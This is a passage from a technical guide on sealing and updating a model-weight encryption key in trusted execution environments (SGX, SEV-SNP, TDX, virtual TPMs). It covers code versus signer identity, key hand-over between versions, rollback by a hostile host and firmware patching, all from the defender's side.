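2. The enclave has the right measurement, so it derives the right sealing key and opens the sealed copy.
3. The host's VM sends its attestation. Its measurement is on the list, so the enclave sends it the weight key.

The host can get the key even when every program behaves as its developer intended. *Secure Distributed Applications the DECENT Way* (Zheng and Arden, 2020) presents a platform that stops this attack, using the example of a ride-sharing service made of several enclaves. One instance of the passenger program trusts an honest trip-matching program, while the host starts another instance that trusts a malicious one. Both instances have the same measurement, so the second can unseal the first one's data and pass it on.

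In DECENT, each program starts with a list of the programs it trusts, identified by their measurements. Two programs communicate only if they have exactly the same list. The platform includes the list in the sealing key:

key = HKDF(measurement-based sealing key, list)

HKDF is a standard function for deriving one key from another. If the host changes the list, the enclave derives a different key and can't open the sealed copy.

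The developers can't avoid the problem by writing the measurements into the programs. If programs A and B each contain the other's measurement, each measurement depends on the other and nobody can calculate either. At least one program has to get its list of measurements from outside its own code.

But the key changes whenever the owner adds a program to the list or updates one that is on it. Zheng and Arden suggest that a new program could request the data from the old one before replacing it. They also note that if the old program has a dangerous flaw, keeping it running to hand over its data gives attackers more time. They propose a separate key for "recovery components", which could retrieve the data if a program is suddenly withdrawn. Whoever controls those components can read any data they can retrieve, so the components need protection at least as strong as the original seal.

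In a simpler design, the developer signs the list. Zheng and Arden accept that this works where everyone trusts one developer, but warn that compromising that developer would be catastrophic. Their platform is for applications that have no single party all participants trust. The model in the running example has a single owner, so a signed list with a version number is probably enough if the enclave can reject old lists.

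SGX's configuration ID can also bind the key to the list. Zheng and Arden mention using a hash of the list as the ID, as an alternative to HKDF. The enclave's signature doesn't cover the ID, as Fortanix's *Upcoming Intel SGX Features Explained* points out, so one signed program can serve several customers with different lists.

The effect of including a configuration ID in the key depends on whether the key also uses exact code identity or signer identity. With exact identity, the ID gives the same protection as DECENT, as long as the program checks its list against the ID. With signer identity, versions 4 and 5 can share a key while the list stays the same, but a thief with the signing key can sign a program that ignores the list, and the host can start that program with the correct ID.

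### Separate choices for firmware and program

On some platforms, the owner can choose between exact code identity and signer identity separately for the confidential VM and the firmware beneath it. Islet, an open-source project for Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), has implemented this for realms, Arm's term for confidential VMs. Islet runs in an emulated environment, so its design hasn't yet been tested on real hardware.

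Islet's *Sealing Key Derivation* describes two keys derived at startup from a secret unique to the machine. The authority-based key depends on each firmware component's signer and type. The measurement-based key depends on the exact firmware. A realm selects one of these keys as the starting point for its sealing key and chooses whether to include its own measurement and security version number. If the developer supplied a description of the realm, the derivation always includes the developer's public key. Without that description, it always includes the realm's measurement, so every update to the realm changes the sealing key.

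Islet recommends three combinations, all of which also include an ID for the realm:

| Firmware key | Realm inputs | What can open the data | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority-based | No measurement or SVN | Any release of the realm, old or new | The realm's own state, or user data from the host |
| Authority-based | SVN | Releases at the same SVN or above | The same data, when old releases must not read new data |
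| Measurement-based | Measurement | The same realm on the same firmware | Keys and certificates that an outside party sends after attestation |

The weight key belongs in the last row, so under Islet's advice, host A would use exact identity for both the firmware and the program. After any update, the program would have to attest again to get the weight key from the owner. The owner could then refuse, for example if the new firmware has a known flaw.

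That is good advice for a secret that the owner can easily resend. It suits a large model service less well, because the provider decides when to patch the firmware. If the provider patches two hundred machines in one night while the key service is down, none of them can load the model afterwards.

Islet also allows a middle option that isn't in the table, which combines an authority-based firmware key with an exact realm measurement. The provider could then patch the firmware without locking the program out, and only the approved build could open the copy. But the authority-based key doesn't depend on the firmware's version. If the host can reload an old, flawed release from the same firmware developer, that release gets the same key as the patched one.

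### Sealing to a virtual TPM

A program in a confidential VM may also be able to seal the weight key with a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip described earlier. Many operating systems already support disk encryption with a TPM, so the owner may not have to write code for each processor's own sealing function.

A TPM keeps its boot measurements in registers that software can only extend, like the RTMRs in TDX. The traditional sealing method, which Schneider and colleagues describe, requires the same register values at unsealing as at sealing. This is exact identity for everything that the registers cover. In TPM 2.0, the program attaches a policy hash to the secret when it seals it. In simplified form, the hash for exact register values is:

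policy = H(check registers ‖ which registers ‖ H(their values))

When the program requests the weight key, the TPM recalculates this hash from its current registers and compares it with the original. A new kernel changes a register, so the hashes differ and the TPM does not release the key.

With a signed policy, the hash contains a public key in place of the register values:

policy = H(accept signed policies ‖ public key)

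The owner then signs a statement for each release that says which register values are acceptable. Opening the weight key takes these steps:

1. The VM boots version 5, and its software extends the registers.
2. The program gives the TPM the owner's signed statement for version 5.
3. The TPM checks the signature and compares the statement with its current registers.
4. If both are right, the TPM accepts the policy and releases the weight key.

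The sealed copy stays the same throughout. The owner only has to publish a new signed statement with each release, which it can do before the update reaches host A. The key that signs these statements now deserves the same protection as an SGX signing key, because anyone who stole it could approve their own VM.

A signed policy doesn't automatically block old releases. The signed statement for version 4 remains valid after version 5 ships, so the host can boot version 4 again and present the old statement. The owner can prevent this with a TPM counter that can only increase. If the statement for version 4 requires the counter to be at most 4, and version 5 raises it to 5, the TPM will reject the old statement from then on.

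All of this assumes that the host can't read or change the virtual TPM, which depends on where the TPM runs. A physical TPM keeps its secrets in a chip, but a virtual TPM is a program that must save its secrets and counters to disk when the VM stops. If the hypervisor runs the virtual TPM, whoever controls the host can read those secrets or report false register values, so neither kind of policy protects the weight key from the host. Such a TPM may still protect the VM from other attackers, so the provider can advertise it truthfully, but it isn't suitable for the weight key.

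COCONUT-SVSM, an open-source project, avoids this by running the virtual TPM inside the confidential VM, at a higher privilege level than the operating system. The processor then protects the TPM's memory from the host and from the VM's own kernel. In early versions, the TPM created new secrets at every start, so data sealed to it could not be unsealed after a restart. The developers have since worked on encrypted storage for the TPM's state.

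Storing that state requires another key, which the virtual TPM can't keep in the state it encrypts. It can derive the key from the processor, or get it from a key service after an attestation. In both cases the owner must again choose between exact code identity and signer identity, this time for the key that encrypts the TPM's state. If that key depends on the exact measurement of the VM's firmware, a firmware update makes the whole TPM unreadable, so the signed policy inside it can't be used. If the TPM's state needs a key service at every start, host A can't restart on its own, even with the weight key sealed to the TPM.

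The owner therefore needs to know from the cloud provider where a virtual TPM runs, what key encrypts its stored state, and which code or person can get that key before relying on it. The owner's verifier should also require a processor attestation that covers the virtual TPM's public key. Otherwise the host could connect the VM to a TPM that the host controls.

### How to decide

The choice depends mostly on who holds the signing key. If the owner of the weights also signs the program and keeps the signing key in an HSM, signer identity with a product ID and SVN adds little risk, since the owner could read the weights anyway. This is the case in the running example, where signer identity lets version 5 open version 4's copy without the key service. If a software vendor or the cloud provider signs the program, the owner should use exact identity and approve new builds itself.

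Under exact code identity, each host needs a new delivery of the weight key whenever its code changes, so the burden depends on how often that happens. A confidential VM that gets a monthly kernel patch and a new serving program every two weeks changes about 38 times a year. Two hundred such hosts need 7,600 deliveries a year, each of which can fail. A small enclave that only holds the key might change twice a year, which makes 400 deliveries across the same hosts. Exact identity is much more practical for the enclave, which is also the program most worth protecting this way.

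If builds aren't reproducible, exact code identity tells the owner which binary is running, but nobody outside the build team can confirm which source code it came from. The owner also has to back up the binary itself. If the only copy is lost, recompiling the source may produce a binary with a different measurement, which won't be able to open the old sealed copy of the key.

Sometimes an outside party, such as a regulator or a customer whose data the model processes, must approve updates. Signer identity can't enforce this, because the signer alone can sign a new program that the seal will accept. The owner can use exact identity with a key service that requires both parties to approve each measurement, or a signed TPM policy whose signing key the parties control jointly. The owner must also give up every other way to get the weight key to an unapproved program, including the spare copy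 in its own key service. A customer that only wants to know which program receives its data can check the program's measurement in an attestation before sending anything, and doesn't need control over the seal.

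## Carrying a sealed key across a software update

Version 5 of the serving program needs the same weight key as version 4, so the 800 GB file on host A stays as it is and only the sealed copy of the key has to change. If the sealing key depends on the signer, version 5 can open version 4's sealed copy by itself. If the sealing key depends on the program's exact code, version 4 has to pass the weight key to version 5 while version 4 can still run. Both procedures are short, but the host may have kept the old program and the old sealed copy, which is a harder problem.

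### Resealing when the key depends on the signer

Write *K*4 and *K*5 for the sealing keys at SVN 4 and SVN 5, and *K*w for the weight key. The update replaces Enc(*K*4, *K*w) with Enc(*K*5, *K*w). On an SGX machine, the steps are:

1. Version 5 starts and reads the values stored beside the sealed copy: SVN 4, the platform's version at the time, and the random KEYID.
2. It requests the sealing key for those values. The processor allows this because 4 is lower than the program's own SVN, and returns *K*4.
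3. It decrypts the sealed copy, checks the tag and erases *K*4.
4. It checks that the result is the weight key that the owner issued.
5. It makes a new request with SVN 5, the current platform version and a new KEYID, and gets *K*5.
6. It encrypts the weight key under *K*5 and writes the result to a new file, leaving the old one in place.
7. It reads the new file back, derives *K*5 again from the stored values, and confirms that the copy opens.
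8. After a trial period, it deletes the old copy.

A program on an AMD machine can follow the same steps by requesting the key for guest SVN 4 and then the key for 5, if both requests select the SVN as an input. The host also has to launch the new image with the ID block that the owner signed for version 5.

Step 4 is easy to leave out. An attacker who has exploited version 4 can derive *K*4 and use it to seal a key of their own. Version 5 would unseal that key without an error, reseal it at SVN 5, and serve whatever weights the attacker had encrypted with it. The owner can prevent this by signing a small file that contains a hash of the real weight key, which version 5 compares with the hash of the key it has just unsealed. The hash doesn't help anyone guess the key, because the key is 256 random bits.

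A release that keeps SVN 4 can use the existing sealed copy of the key. SGX stores the SVN in 16 bits, so a build system that raised it 50 times a day would run out of values in about three and a half years.

### Handing the key over when it depends on exact code

If the sealing key depends on the program's exact identity, version 5 can't derive version 4's key, *K*4, so version 4 has to open the sealed copy and send the weight key to version 5. The host carries every message between the two programs, so they have to check each other's identity and use an encrypted channel.

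Anati and colleagues describe a local attestation between two SGX enclaves that provides both. The processor authenticates a report with a key that only the receiving enclave can request, so the receiver knows that the report came from its own machine. Applied to the update, the exchange is:

1. The owner works out version 5's measurement and signs an approval that contains it.
2. The host starts version 5 while version 4 is running.
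3. Version 5 creates a temporary key pair for a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a method by which two parties agree on a secret over a line that others can read. It puts a hash of its public key in a report and sends both to version 4.
4. Version 4 verifies the report, checks the owner's signature on the approval, and compares the approved measurement with the one in the report. It also refuses an enclave in debug mode.
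5. Version 4 sends back a report that covers its own temporary public key. Version 5 verifies it and checks that the measurement is version 4's, since a false sender could supply a false weight key.
6. Both sides calculate the same secret. Version 4 encrypts the weight key under it and sends the result.
7. Version 5 seals the weight key under its own sealing key, reads the copy back and confirms that it opens.
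8. Version 4 erases the weight key from its memory and stops.

Version 4 has to include the code for steps 4 to 6 before version 5 exists. If the owner forgot to include it, version 5 can get the weight key only from the owner's key service.

Two confidential VMs can make the same exchange with signed attestations. If host A is a GPU machine, though, it probably can't run two full copies of the service at once, because version 4's VM is using the GPUs. Version 5 doesn't need GPUs or weights to receive a 32-byte key, so the host can start it without them, let it seal the key, and restart it with the GPUs once version 4 has stopped. The owner should check that version 5 has the same measurement both times it starts, or it won't be able to unseal the key after the restart.

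Oasis, a blockchain project, keeps its network's encryption keys in enclaves called key managers, which seal the keys to an exact version of the code on one processor. According to Oasis' *Upgrading Key Managers*, the operator deletes the node's local state during an upgrade, and the new version copies the keys from other nodes instead of receiving them from the old version. This works only while another node still has the keys, and Oasis warns operators that the keys must survive even a catastrophically failed upgrade.

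### Who may approve version 5

Version 5's measurement doesn't exist when the owner builds version 4, so the owner can instead build a public key into version 4 and have it accept any measurement signed with the matching private key. Whoever holds that private key decides which software may receive the weight key, so the host's operator shouldn't hold it.

*Keys in the Clouds* (Kurnikov, Mannan and colleagues, 2018) works through this problem for a service that stores many people's personal keys, such as the ones they use to sign email. The keys stay in an SGX enclave, which seals its database to its exact code. If the operator alone could approve an upgrade, a malicious or coerced operator could install an enclave that leaks the keys and call it a new version. Kurnikov and colleagues therefore propose that the users approve each upgrade:

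1. The user checks that the new enclave is trustworthy and notes its measurement.
2. The user sends the old enclave an upgrade command with their password and that measurement.
3. The old enclave verifies the new enclave's attestation and compares its measurement with the one the user sent.
4. If they match, the old enclave transfers that user's keys.

The paper lists this as an extension to its system and doesn't report building it. If a user doesn't respond, their keys stay in the old enclave, so the operator has to keep running that enclave or cut the user off.

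In Oasis, a group decides which new enclaves may receive the master secret. Its key managers follow a policy document that lists these enclaves under may_replicate, and an enclave accepts the policy only if a set number of key holders have signed it. Zheng and Arden suggest a similar check, in which a separate enclave collects signed approvals from everyone whose data the new program could affect and then certifies the program.

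The weights on host A have one owner, so one approval is enough. The owner could still require two signatures from different employees, so that a single stolen account can't approve a malicious build.

An approval also has to stop working at some point. Suppose the owner approves version 5, then finds a serious flaw in it a month later and moves to version 6. The host can still restart version 4, give it the old approval and have it send the weight key to version 5. An expiry date helps only if version 4 has a clock that the host can't set. Alternatively, version 4 can compare a number in the approval with a counter that only goes up.

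### Calculating the new measurement before the update

The owner must know version 5's measurement to sign an approval. Anati and colleagues explain that each SGX enclave comes with a signed certificate containing its expected measurement, so the owner can read it there.

A confidential VM has more parts to account for. Besides the virtual firmware and the kernel, Linux normally loads an initial disk, a small file system that it uses before the main disk is ready, and reads its startup options from a command line. Changing any of these can change the VM's identity:

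| What changes | SEV-SNP measurement | TDX measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual firmware | Changes | MRTD changes |
| Kernel, initial disk or command line | Changes if the measured firmware pages include their hashes | An RTMR changes |
| Serving program on the main disk | Changes only if a measured part contains the disk's hash | Same, or if the boot software records the program in an RTMR |
| Number of virtual processors | Changes | Can change an RTMR |

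The serving program is usually on the main disk, so the measured boot code has to verify it. Linux can check a read-only disk against a single hash, and the owner can put that hash on the command line. A one-line change to the program then changes the disk's hash, the command line and the VM's measurement.

The owner can calculate the values on a build machine. On TDX, for example, suppose one RTMR records the command line and then the initial disk. The register starts as 48 zero bytes, so its final value is:

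*r*1 = SHA-384(48 zero bytes ‖ hash of the command line)

*r*2 = SHA-384(*r*1 ‖ hash of the initial disk)

A real register usually has more entries, and the boot software keeps a log of them. The owner can take the log from a test boot of version 4, replace the hashes of the parts that changed and repeat the calculation. The hashes must cover exactly the bytes that the boot software hashes, so even an extra space on the command line changes the result. AMD's firmware also builds its measurement one page at a time. The owner can reproduce it from the firmware image, the hashes of the other parts and the starting state of the virtual processors.

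The owner should then start version 5 on a test machine and compare its attestation with the calculated values, to catch any mismatch before it makes the hand-over fail on two hundred machines. A mismatch may mean that the host is launching the VM with a different number of processors or another build of the virtual firmware.

The key service's list also needs the new value. In Containment Chamber's *AWS KMS Policy for TEE Auto-Unseal*, which covers Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, the operator gets the new image's hash from Amazon's command-line tool and adds it to the key service's policy alongside the old one before rolling out the release. Machines on either version can then get their keys during the changeover.

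### What the host may have kept

All of these steps can go perfectly and still leave the weight key exposed. Suppose version 4 has a flaw that lets an attacker read its memory. The owner fixes it in version 5, and host A reseals the key at SVN 5. A hostile host can then do the following:

1. Before the update, it copies version 4's program, its sealed copy and the encrypted weights.
2. It lets the update go ahead, and the owner receives a valid attestation from version 5.
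3. Later, it starts version 4 again on host A and gives it the old sealed copy.
4. Version 4 requests the sealing key for SVN 4, which it may do, and unseals the weight key.
5. The host exploits the flaw and reads the weight key from version 4's memory.

The host can now decrypt both the weights it copied and those version 5 is serving, because resealing didn't change the weight key. Publishing the update may even have helped expose the flaw, since an attacker can compare the two versions.

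Anati and colleagues claim only that the SVN rule protects future secrets from old software. The rule does not protect the weight key from version 4, because the key is older than the update and version 4 already has a copy.

After an update, version 4 can still open any copy of the key that it sealed. Deleting the old copy doesn't prevent this, because the host controls the disk and may have a duplicate. Sealing the key to the program's exact identity doesn't prevent it either, because version 4 still has the identity it sealed to. Removing version 4 from the key service's list has no effect if the program doesn't contact the service. Patching the platform doesn't help because a patched platform can still derive its older keys.

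Version 4 could check whether the owner has withdrawn it before it unseals anything. Zheng and Arden describe a revocation list that programs fetch regularly, with a program shutting itself down if it gets no answer, although their prototype doesn't include this. The check would make every restart depend on the network, which sealing was meant to avoid. It also wouldn't stop an attacker who can take over version 4 before the check runs, because any code inside the enclave can request the sealing key. A version counter on the machine would remove the need for a network, but the same attacker could skip that check too.

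The attack works only if version 4 runs on host A, because another processor derives different keys, and if version 4's flaw can reveal the weight key or the sealing key. A bug that only crashes the service or corrupts its answers may need an urgent update, but the owner doesn't have to treat the weight key as exposed.

### Firmware that refuses to start the old version

The attack would stop at step 3 if the machine refused to start version 4. Keyfort, a research toolkit for small devices such as car computers, adds this refusal to RISC-V processors. RISC-V is an open processor design whose TEEs rely on a piece of trusted firmware called the security monitor. Wilde, Briongos and colleagues (2026), in *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments*, describe how Keyfort's version of the monitor supervises the whole update:

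1. The person or company in charge of the device sends the monitor the software's ID and the new version number. The monitor checks that they may update it, and that exactly one enclave with this ID and a lower version exists.
2. The device loads the new version. The monitor creates its enclave but doesn't let it run.
3. The updater requests the transfer and gives the measurements of both enclaves. The monitor checks them, confirms that the IDs match and that the new version is higher, and starts a timer.
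4. The old enclave asks the monitor for a transport key, *k* = H(*s*, *m*S, *m*D). Here *s* is a new random value, and *m*S and *m*D are the measurements of the old and new enclaves.
5. The old enclave encrypts its data under *k*, hands over the result and stops accepting input.
6. The monitor pauses the old enclave and activates the new one.
7. The new enclave gets *k* from the monitor and decrypts the data, but doesn't accept input yet.
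8. The new enclave reports success. The monitor records the new version as the latest, destroys the old enclave, clears its record of the update and tells the new enclave to begin.

If the timer runs out before step 8, the monitor destroys the new enclave and resumes the old one. It does the same after a crash, using a record in permanent storage. Because *s* changes with each attempt, data from a failed update can't be used in the next one.

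After a successful update, the monitor won't start any lower version. It stores the latest version number in a protected part of the device's flash memory, which is designed to prevent anyone from restoring an older value. A host that kept version 4 and its sealed copy couldn't run version 4 on that device again. The owner can't go back either, so if version 5 is broken, the owner has to release a version 6.

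Wilde and colleagues measured the update on a 1.5 GHz RISC-V board. With up to 16 KB of data, it took 0.6 to 0.7 seconds, and the service was unavailable for less than 10 milliseconds. With 1 MB, it took 3.5 seconds, and the service was unavailable for 2.9 seconds. These times exclude setting up the encrypted connection to the updater, which the team expects to add 100 to 200 milliseconds. The update and migration code adds about 540 lines to the monitor.

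The weight key is only 32 bytes, so the transfer would be quick. But Keyfort never lets both versions run at once, so version 5 couldn't start decrypting the weights until version 4 had stopped. At the disk speed given earlier, the model would be offline for more than three minutes. Keyfort has this rule because two running versions could change the same data in different ways. The weight key doesn't change during the update, so the model's owner could safely let version 4 keep serving while version 5 loads, if the machine has room for both.

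Wilde and colleagues say that no commercial TEE offers this kind of end-to-end support, and that SGX leaves updates to the application, so old and new versions can run side by side. Keyfort's protection also depends on a sound monitor and on storage that an attacker can't roll back.

### When the weight key has to change

On host A, nothing stops version 4 from starting again. If its flaw can leak the weight key, the owner should assume that a hostile host has the key or can get it. The owner can then issue a new weight key and encrypt the weights again, but how much this helps depends on what the attacker has. In this table, the attacker can run version 4 on host A:

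| What the attacker kept | After resealing only | After re-encrypting under a new weight key |
|---|---|---|
| The old sealed copy and the old weight file | Can read the weights | Can still read the old weight file |
| The old sealed copy only | Can read the current weight file | Can't read the new weight file |
| Neither | Can't read the weights | Can't read the weights |

An 800 GB disk is cheap, so the owner should assume that a hostile host has kept the old weight file. Re-encrypting the weights is worthwhile against somebody who has only the small sealed copy of the key, for example from a stolen backup, and later gains access to host A. It's the only remedy in that case, because every other measure leaves the current file readable with the old key.

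Protecting the next model requires a new weight key. If the owner encrypts the new weights under the old key, version 4 can open them as soon as they arrive. The owner should release the new key only to programs at SVN 5 or above, and should first make sure that version 5 has stopped sealing at SVN 4.

Re-encrypting the file on host A takes about five minutes at the speeds given earlier. Sending a new file to two hundred hosts would transfer 160 TB, which takes about 36 hours over a single 10 Gbit/s connection. It's therefore faster to send each host the new key and have version 5 re-encrypt the weights inside the TEE.

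An owner who can't accept this risk can skip sealing and have the key service deliver the weight key at every start. The service can then refuse version 4 once version 5 is ready. But the host can still keep an existing instance of version 4 running indefinitely, with the key in its memory.

### A safe order for the update

The safest order keeps two sealed copies, one for each version, until version 5 has proved itself:

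1. Check that the key service still has the weight key, and that it releases the key to version 5 on a test machine.
2. Approve version 5. For an ordinary release, leave version 4 on the key service's list. For a security fix, remove version 4 immediately.
3. Update host A alone. Version 5 gets the weight key by resealing or by hand-over, and writes its copy to a new file.
4. Block the connection to the key service, restart version 5 and check that it opens its own copy.
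5. Run version 5 for a trial period with both copies on the disk. If it fails, start version 4 again with the old copy.
6. Update the other hosts in groups, in the same way.
7. Delete the old copies and withdraw any remaining approvals for version 4.
8. If version 4's flaw could leak the weight key, issue a new one and re-encrypt the weights.

Removing version 4 from the list in step 2 doesn't cause an outage, because hosts that still run it can restart from their sealed copies. The connection has to be off in step 4 because many programs quietly request the key again if unsealing fails, so the test would otherwise pass even if the new sealed copy were useless.

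A hostile host could keep the old copy whatever the owner does, so retaining it during the trial gives that host nothing new. It does help someone who breaks in later, so after a security fix the trial should last days rather than months. Step 8 comes last because it makes rollback impossible, since version 4 can't use the new weight key. If someone appears to be exploiting the flaw already, the owner may prefer to give up the rollback and change the key at once.

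Version 5 should write its copy under a temporary name, flush it to disk and then rename it. On Linux, a rename within one file system happens in a single step, so a crash can't leave a half-written file under the final name. If the machine crashes after version 5 reseals the key but before the old copy is deleted, both copies remain and contain the same weight key. The program can open the newer copy and delete the older one later.

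### Failures during an update

Most failures cost time rather than the weight key, as long as the key service works:

| What went wrong | What the owner sees | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| With exact identity, somebody removed version 4 before the hand-over | Version 5 starts, but the tag on the old copy doesn't match | Restore the identical version 4 binary, or use the key service |
| Version 5 resealed at SVN 5, deleted the old copy and then failed | Version 4 gets SGX_INVALID_ISVSVN | Restore the old copy from a backup, or use the key service |
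| The machine crashed while writing the new copy | A leftover temporary file, while the old copy still opens | Delete the file and reseal |
| The machine crashed between resealing and deletion | Two valid copies and no error | Delete the old one after the trial |
| The approval contains the wrong measurement | Version 4 refuses the hand-over | Compare version 5's attestation with the calculated values |
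| Somebody tested the update with a debug build | The tag doesn't match, but only in the test | Repeat the test with a release build |

The debug failure looks like a broken update, but debug and release builds always get different sealing keys, as Intel's *Video Series* also explains.

If version 5 fails after the old copies are gone, the owner can restore the old behaviour without lowering the SVN by adding only the security fix to version 4's source code and signing the result with SVN 5. With signer identity, that build can open everything version 5 has sealed. With exact identity, the build counts as a new program, so version 5 has to be working well enough to hand over the key.

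## Carrying a sealed key across firmware and microcode updates

With version 5 running, the provider has to patch host A itself. A flaw in the processor's microcode or firmware can expose every program on the machine, and updating the serving program won't fix it. The patch does not change the 800 GB file or the weight key, but it raises the platform's security version number, which is an input to the sealing key.

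TCB recovery follows the same rule as a program update, so a platform can derive the sealing keys for its current TCB version and earlier ones, but not for later ones. After a patch, version 5 can therefore open its old sealed copy of the weight key and reseal the weight key under the new TCB version. If the host kept the old copy, it can still be opened on the flawed firmware.

### Why the keys only go one way

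AMD gets this rule from a chain of hashes. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe how the chip turns a fused root seed into a different seed for each firmware version. In simplified form:

seed for version *v* − 1 = H(seed for version *v*)

The chain starts with the root seed at version 255. Firmware at version 29 receives that seed hashed 226 times, and firmware at version 28 receives it hashed 227 times. Version 29 can therefore derive version 28's seed by hashing its own once more, but deriving a newer version's seed would require reversing the hash. The bootloader, the SEV-SNP firmware and the microcode each have such a chain, and each chain after the first starts from the result of the previous one.

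Intel's servers store a list of keys instead. According to Intel's *SGX Multi-Package Attestation Components*, the microcode generates a new platform key whenever the machine starts with a higher microcode version than before, and adds it to the list. Older microcode can't access keys for versions higher than its own. Unlike an AMD chip, which can recompute its old seeds at any time, an Intel server needs its stored list, which can be lost.

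### SGX and the microcode version

Since an SGX program can't compare two CPUSVNs itself, it requests a sealing key for the one saved with the sealed copy and looks at the result:

| Saved and current CPUSVN | Request for the saved value | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| The same | Succeeds | The platform's version hasn't changed since sealing |
| Different | Succeeds | Every component is the same or newer, so the program should reseal |
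| Different | SGX_INVALID_CPUSVN | Some component is older, or the saved value is damaged |

The provider can load new microcode while host A is running, but this alone doesn't change the CPUSVN. An enclave that ran under flawed microcode may already have leaked its secrets, so the processor keeps reporting the microcode version it recorded when SGX was first used after the restart (Intel, 2021). If version 5 reseals the weight key right after a live update, it seals it to the old CPUSVN again.

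A restart solves this. Some processors also have an instruction, EUPDATESVN, that updates the number without one:

1. The host loads the new microcode on every core.
2. It stops all enclaves and prevents new ones from starting.
3. It clears every page of enclave memory.
4. It executes EUPDATESVN, which checks that the memory is empty and updates the CPUSVN.
5. It starts the enclaves again.

If the instruction returns SGX_NO_UPDATE, the number was already current, and the provider should check that it loaded the right microcode. Intel warns that some patches take full effect only when the BIOS loads them, so those still need a restart. In either case, every enclave stops, and the program needs its sealed copy to resume.

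An Intel server also has to register its new platform key before it can get an attestation certificate for the new version. Intel notes that SGX works without registration, but remote attestation doesn't. After the patch, the owner's key service may therefore refuse to give host A the key, even though host A can still open its sealed copy. An owner who deletes the sealed copies before patching, planning to redeliver the key afterwards, could cause an outage on every host. Intel says TCB recoveries generally happen at most twice a year, so 200 hosts would need up to 400 reseals a year.

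### Current, committed and reported versions on AMD

An SEV-SNP machine keeps several TCB versions, and they can differ during an update:

| Version | What it describes | Its role in an update |
|---|---|---|
| Current | The firmware running now | Rises when the provider installs new firmware |
| Committed | The version below which the provider can't roll back | Sets the highest version a sealing request may use |
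| Reported | The version that attestation reports present | May stay behind until the provider raises it |

The provider normally installs the new firmware, tries it out and then commits it. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the commit command, SNP_COMMIT, prevents a return to the earlier firmware and raises the reported version to match the installed one. Another command, SNP_SET_CONFIG, lets the host set the reported version. A patched machine can therefore report a low version, but the owner should still refuse that report because it doesn't prove the patch is installed.

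Until the firmware update is committed, the host can reload the flawed firmware with an ordinary command. The program should wait for the commit before it reseals. If it reseals earlier, the highest version it can use is the old one, so the flawed firmware can still derive the new copy's sealing key.

A hostile host can also roll back the firmware by writing an old version to the machine's flash chip and restarting. Shen and Qin assume an attacker who can do this. The chain of hashes is meant to make the rollback useless, because the old firmware receives only an old seed.

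Since the VCEK itself depends on a TCB version, the owner should test whether a patch changes the sealing key before patching all two hundred hosts. The restart test described earlier will show this if the program uses the old tcb_version both before and after the patch. If the hashes differ, the sealed copies won't open after the patch, and every host will need the key service.

### Updating TDX while the TD keeps running

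In TDX, the effect of an update depends on which layer it changes. Intel distinguishes three layers:

| What the provider updates | What has to restart |
|---|---|
| Processor level, including microcode | The whole machine |
| TDX module | Nothing, if the module supports updates that preserve TDs |
| Attestation enclaves | Only those enclaves, though one of them then needs a new certificate |

A sealing request contains a version for each of the first two layers, CPUSVN for the first and TEE_TCB_SVN for the second. After a live module update, the TD's attestation report contains both the module version that was running when the TD started (TEE_TCB_SVN) and the one running now (TEE_TCB_SVN_2). The report keeps the launch-time version because a flawed module may have compromised the TD before the update. SGX keeps the old CPUSVN for the same reason.

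The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* adds a detail that can cause trouble for sealing. A module that the kernel loads at run time replaces only the copy in memory. At the next reboot, the BIOS loads its own copy again, which may be older:

| Moment | TEE_TCB_SVN | TEE_TCB_SVN_2 |
|---|---|---|
| The TD starts under the old module | Old | Old |
| The provider updates the module while the TD runs | Old | New |
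| The TD restarts, but the machine doesn't | New | New |
| The machine reboots with the old module in its BIOS | Old | Old |

If the program reseals at the new number in the third row, it probably can't open that copy in the fourth, because an old module shouldn't be able to derive a newer key. The copy should open again once the provider loads the new module and restarts the TD, but a power cut could take the service down until somebody does this. The provider should therefore update the BIOS copy of the module too, or load the new module at every boot before starting any TDs. The program should keep its old sealed copy until the provider has done one of these.

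The program also shouldn't reseal in the case shown in the second row. Intel's interface draft doesn't make clear whether a TD may request a key for a version above the one it started under, so it is safer to use the launch-time value and reseal after the TD restarts. Programs that get a key through Cocoon have a different problem, because that key changes when the module changes and the old one is no longer available.

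### A safe order for the patch

For host A, the whole procedure looks like this:

1. The owner checks that the key service still has the weight key.
2. The provider patches host A and restarts it. On an AMD machine, it also commits the firmware.
3. The owner's verifier requests a new attestation and checks that it shows the patched version.
4. The program opens the sealed copy with a key for the old version.
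5. It reseals the weight key at the new version in a separate file, reads the file back and confirms that it opens.
6. The owner blocks the connection to the key service and restarts the program, to check that the new copy works by itself.
7. After a trial period, the program deletes the old copy.
8. The owner decides whether to replace the weight key.

For step 3, the owner needs to know the version number that a particular fix produces. For example, a table in *AMD Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), by the German server maker Thomas-Krenn, lists a vulnerability in AMD's EPYC 7003 (Milan) processors whose fix dates from December 2025. A patched machine should show an SEV-SNP firmware version of at least 1D in hexadecimal (29 in decimal).

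Some fixes show up in the attestation outside the version numbers. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a flaw that could let an attacker with physical access run code on the Secure Processor, and lists both the fixed firmware and a bit in the platform information. A verifier that checks only version numbers could miss that bit.

If registration delays the attestation, the program can do step 4 first and keep the service running. It should not start step 5 until the owner has confirmed the patch.

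Intel's SDK handles step 4 but not step 5. Anand, a developer on Intel's forum, asked whether a program must retrieve the previous platform's sealing key after TCB recovery, and was told that the SDK's functions handle it because the sealed data contains everything they need. The program can therefore keep opening its old copy for years without anyone noticing that the copy is still sealed at the flawed version. To avoid this, the program should compare the saved and current versions at every start and reseal if the platform is newer.

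### Whether to replace the weight key

Intel lists booting a server with older microcode as supported, and the server keeps its existing platform keys. A hostile host can therefore boot the server with flawed microcode, give the program the old sealed copy of the key and exploit the flaw. Unlike a flaw in version 4 of the program, a platform flaw also exposes the latest release.

The owner can make the next release request a sealing key for a CPUSVN known to be patched and stop if the request fails. This check catches a provider's accidental rollback. It doesn't stop an attacker who starts an earlier release without the check, or one who can use the flaw to read the sealing key.

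The decision depends on what the flaw could reveal and whether anyone had the chance to exploit it:

| What the flaw could reveal | What the owner should do |
|---|---|
| No secrets, for example if it only crashes the machine | Reseal and keep the weight key |
| TEE memory or sealing keys, with no sign that anyone exploited it | Reseal, re-encrypt the weights under a new key, and use another new key for the next model |
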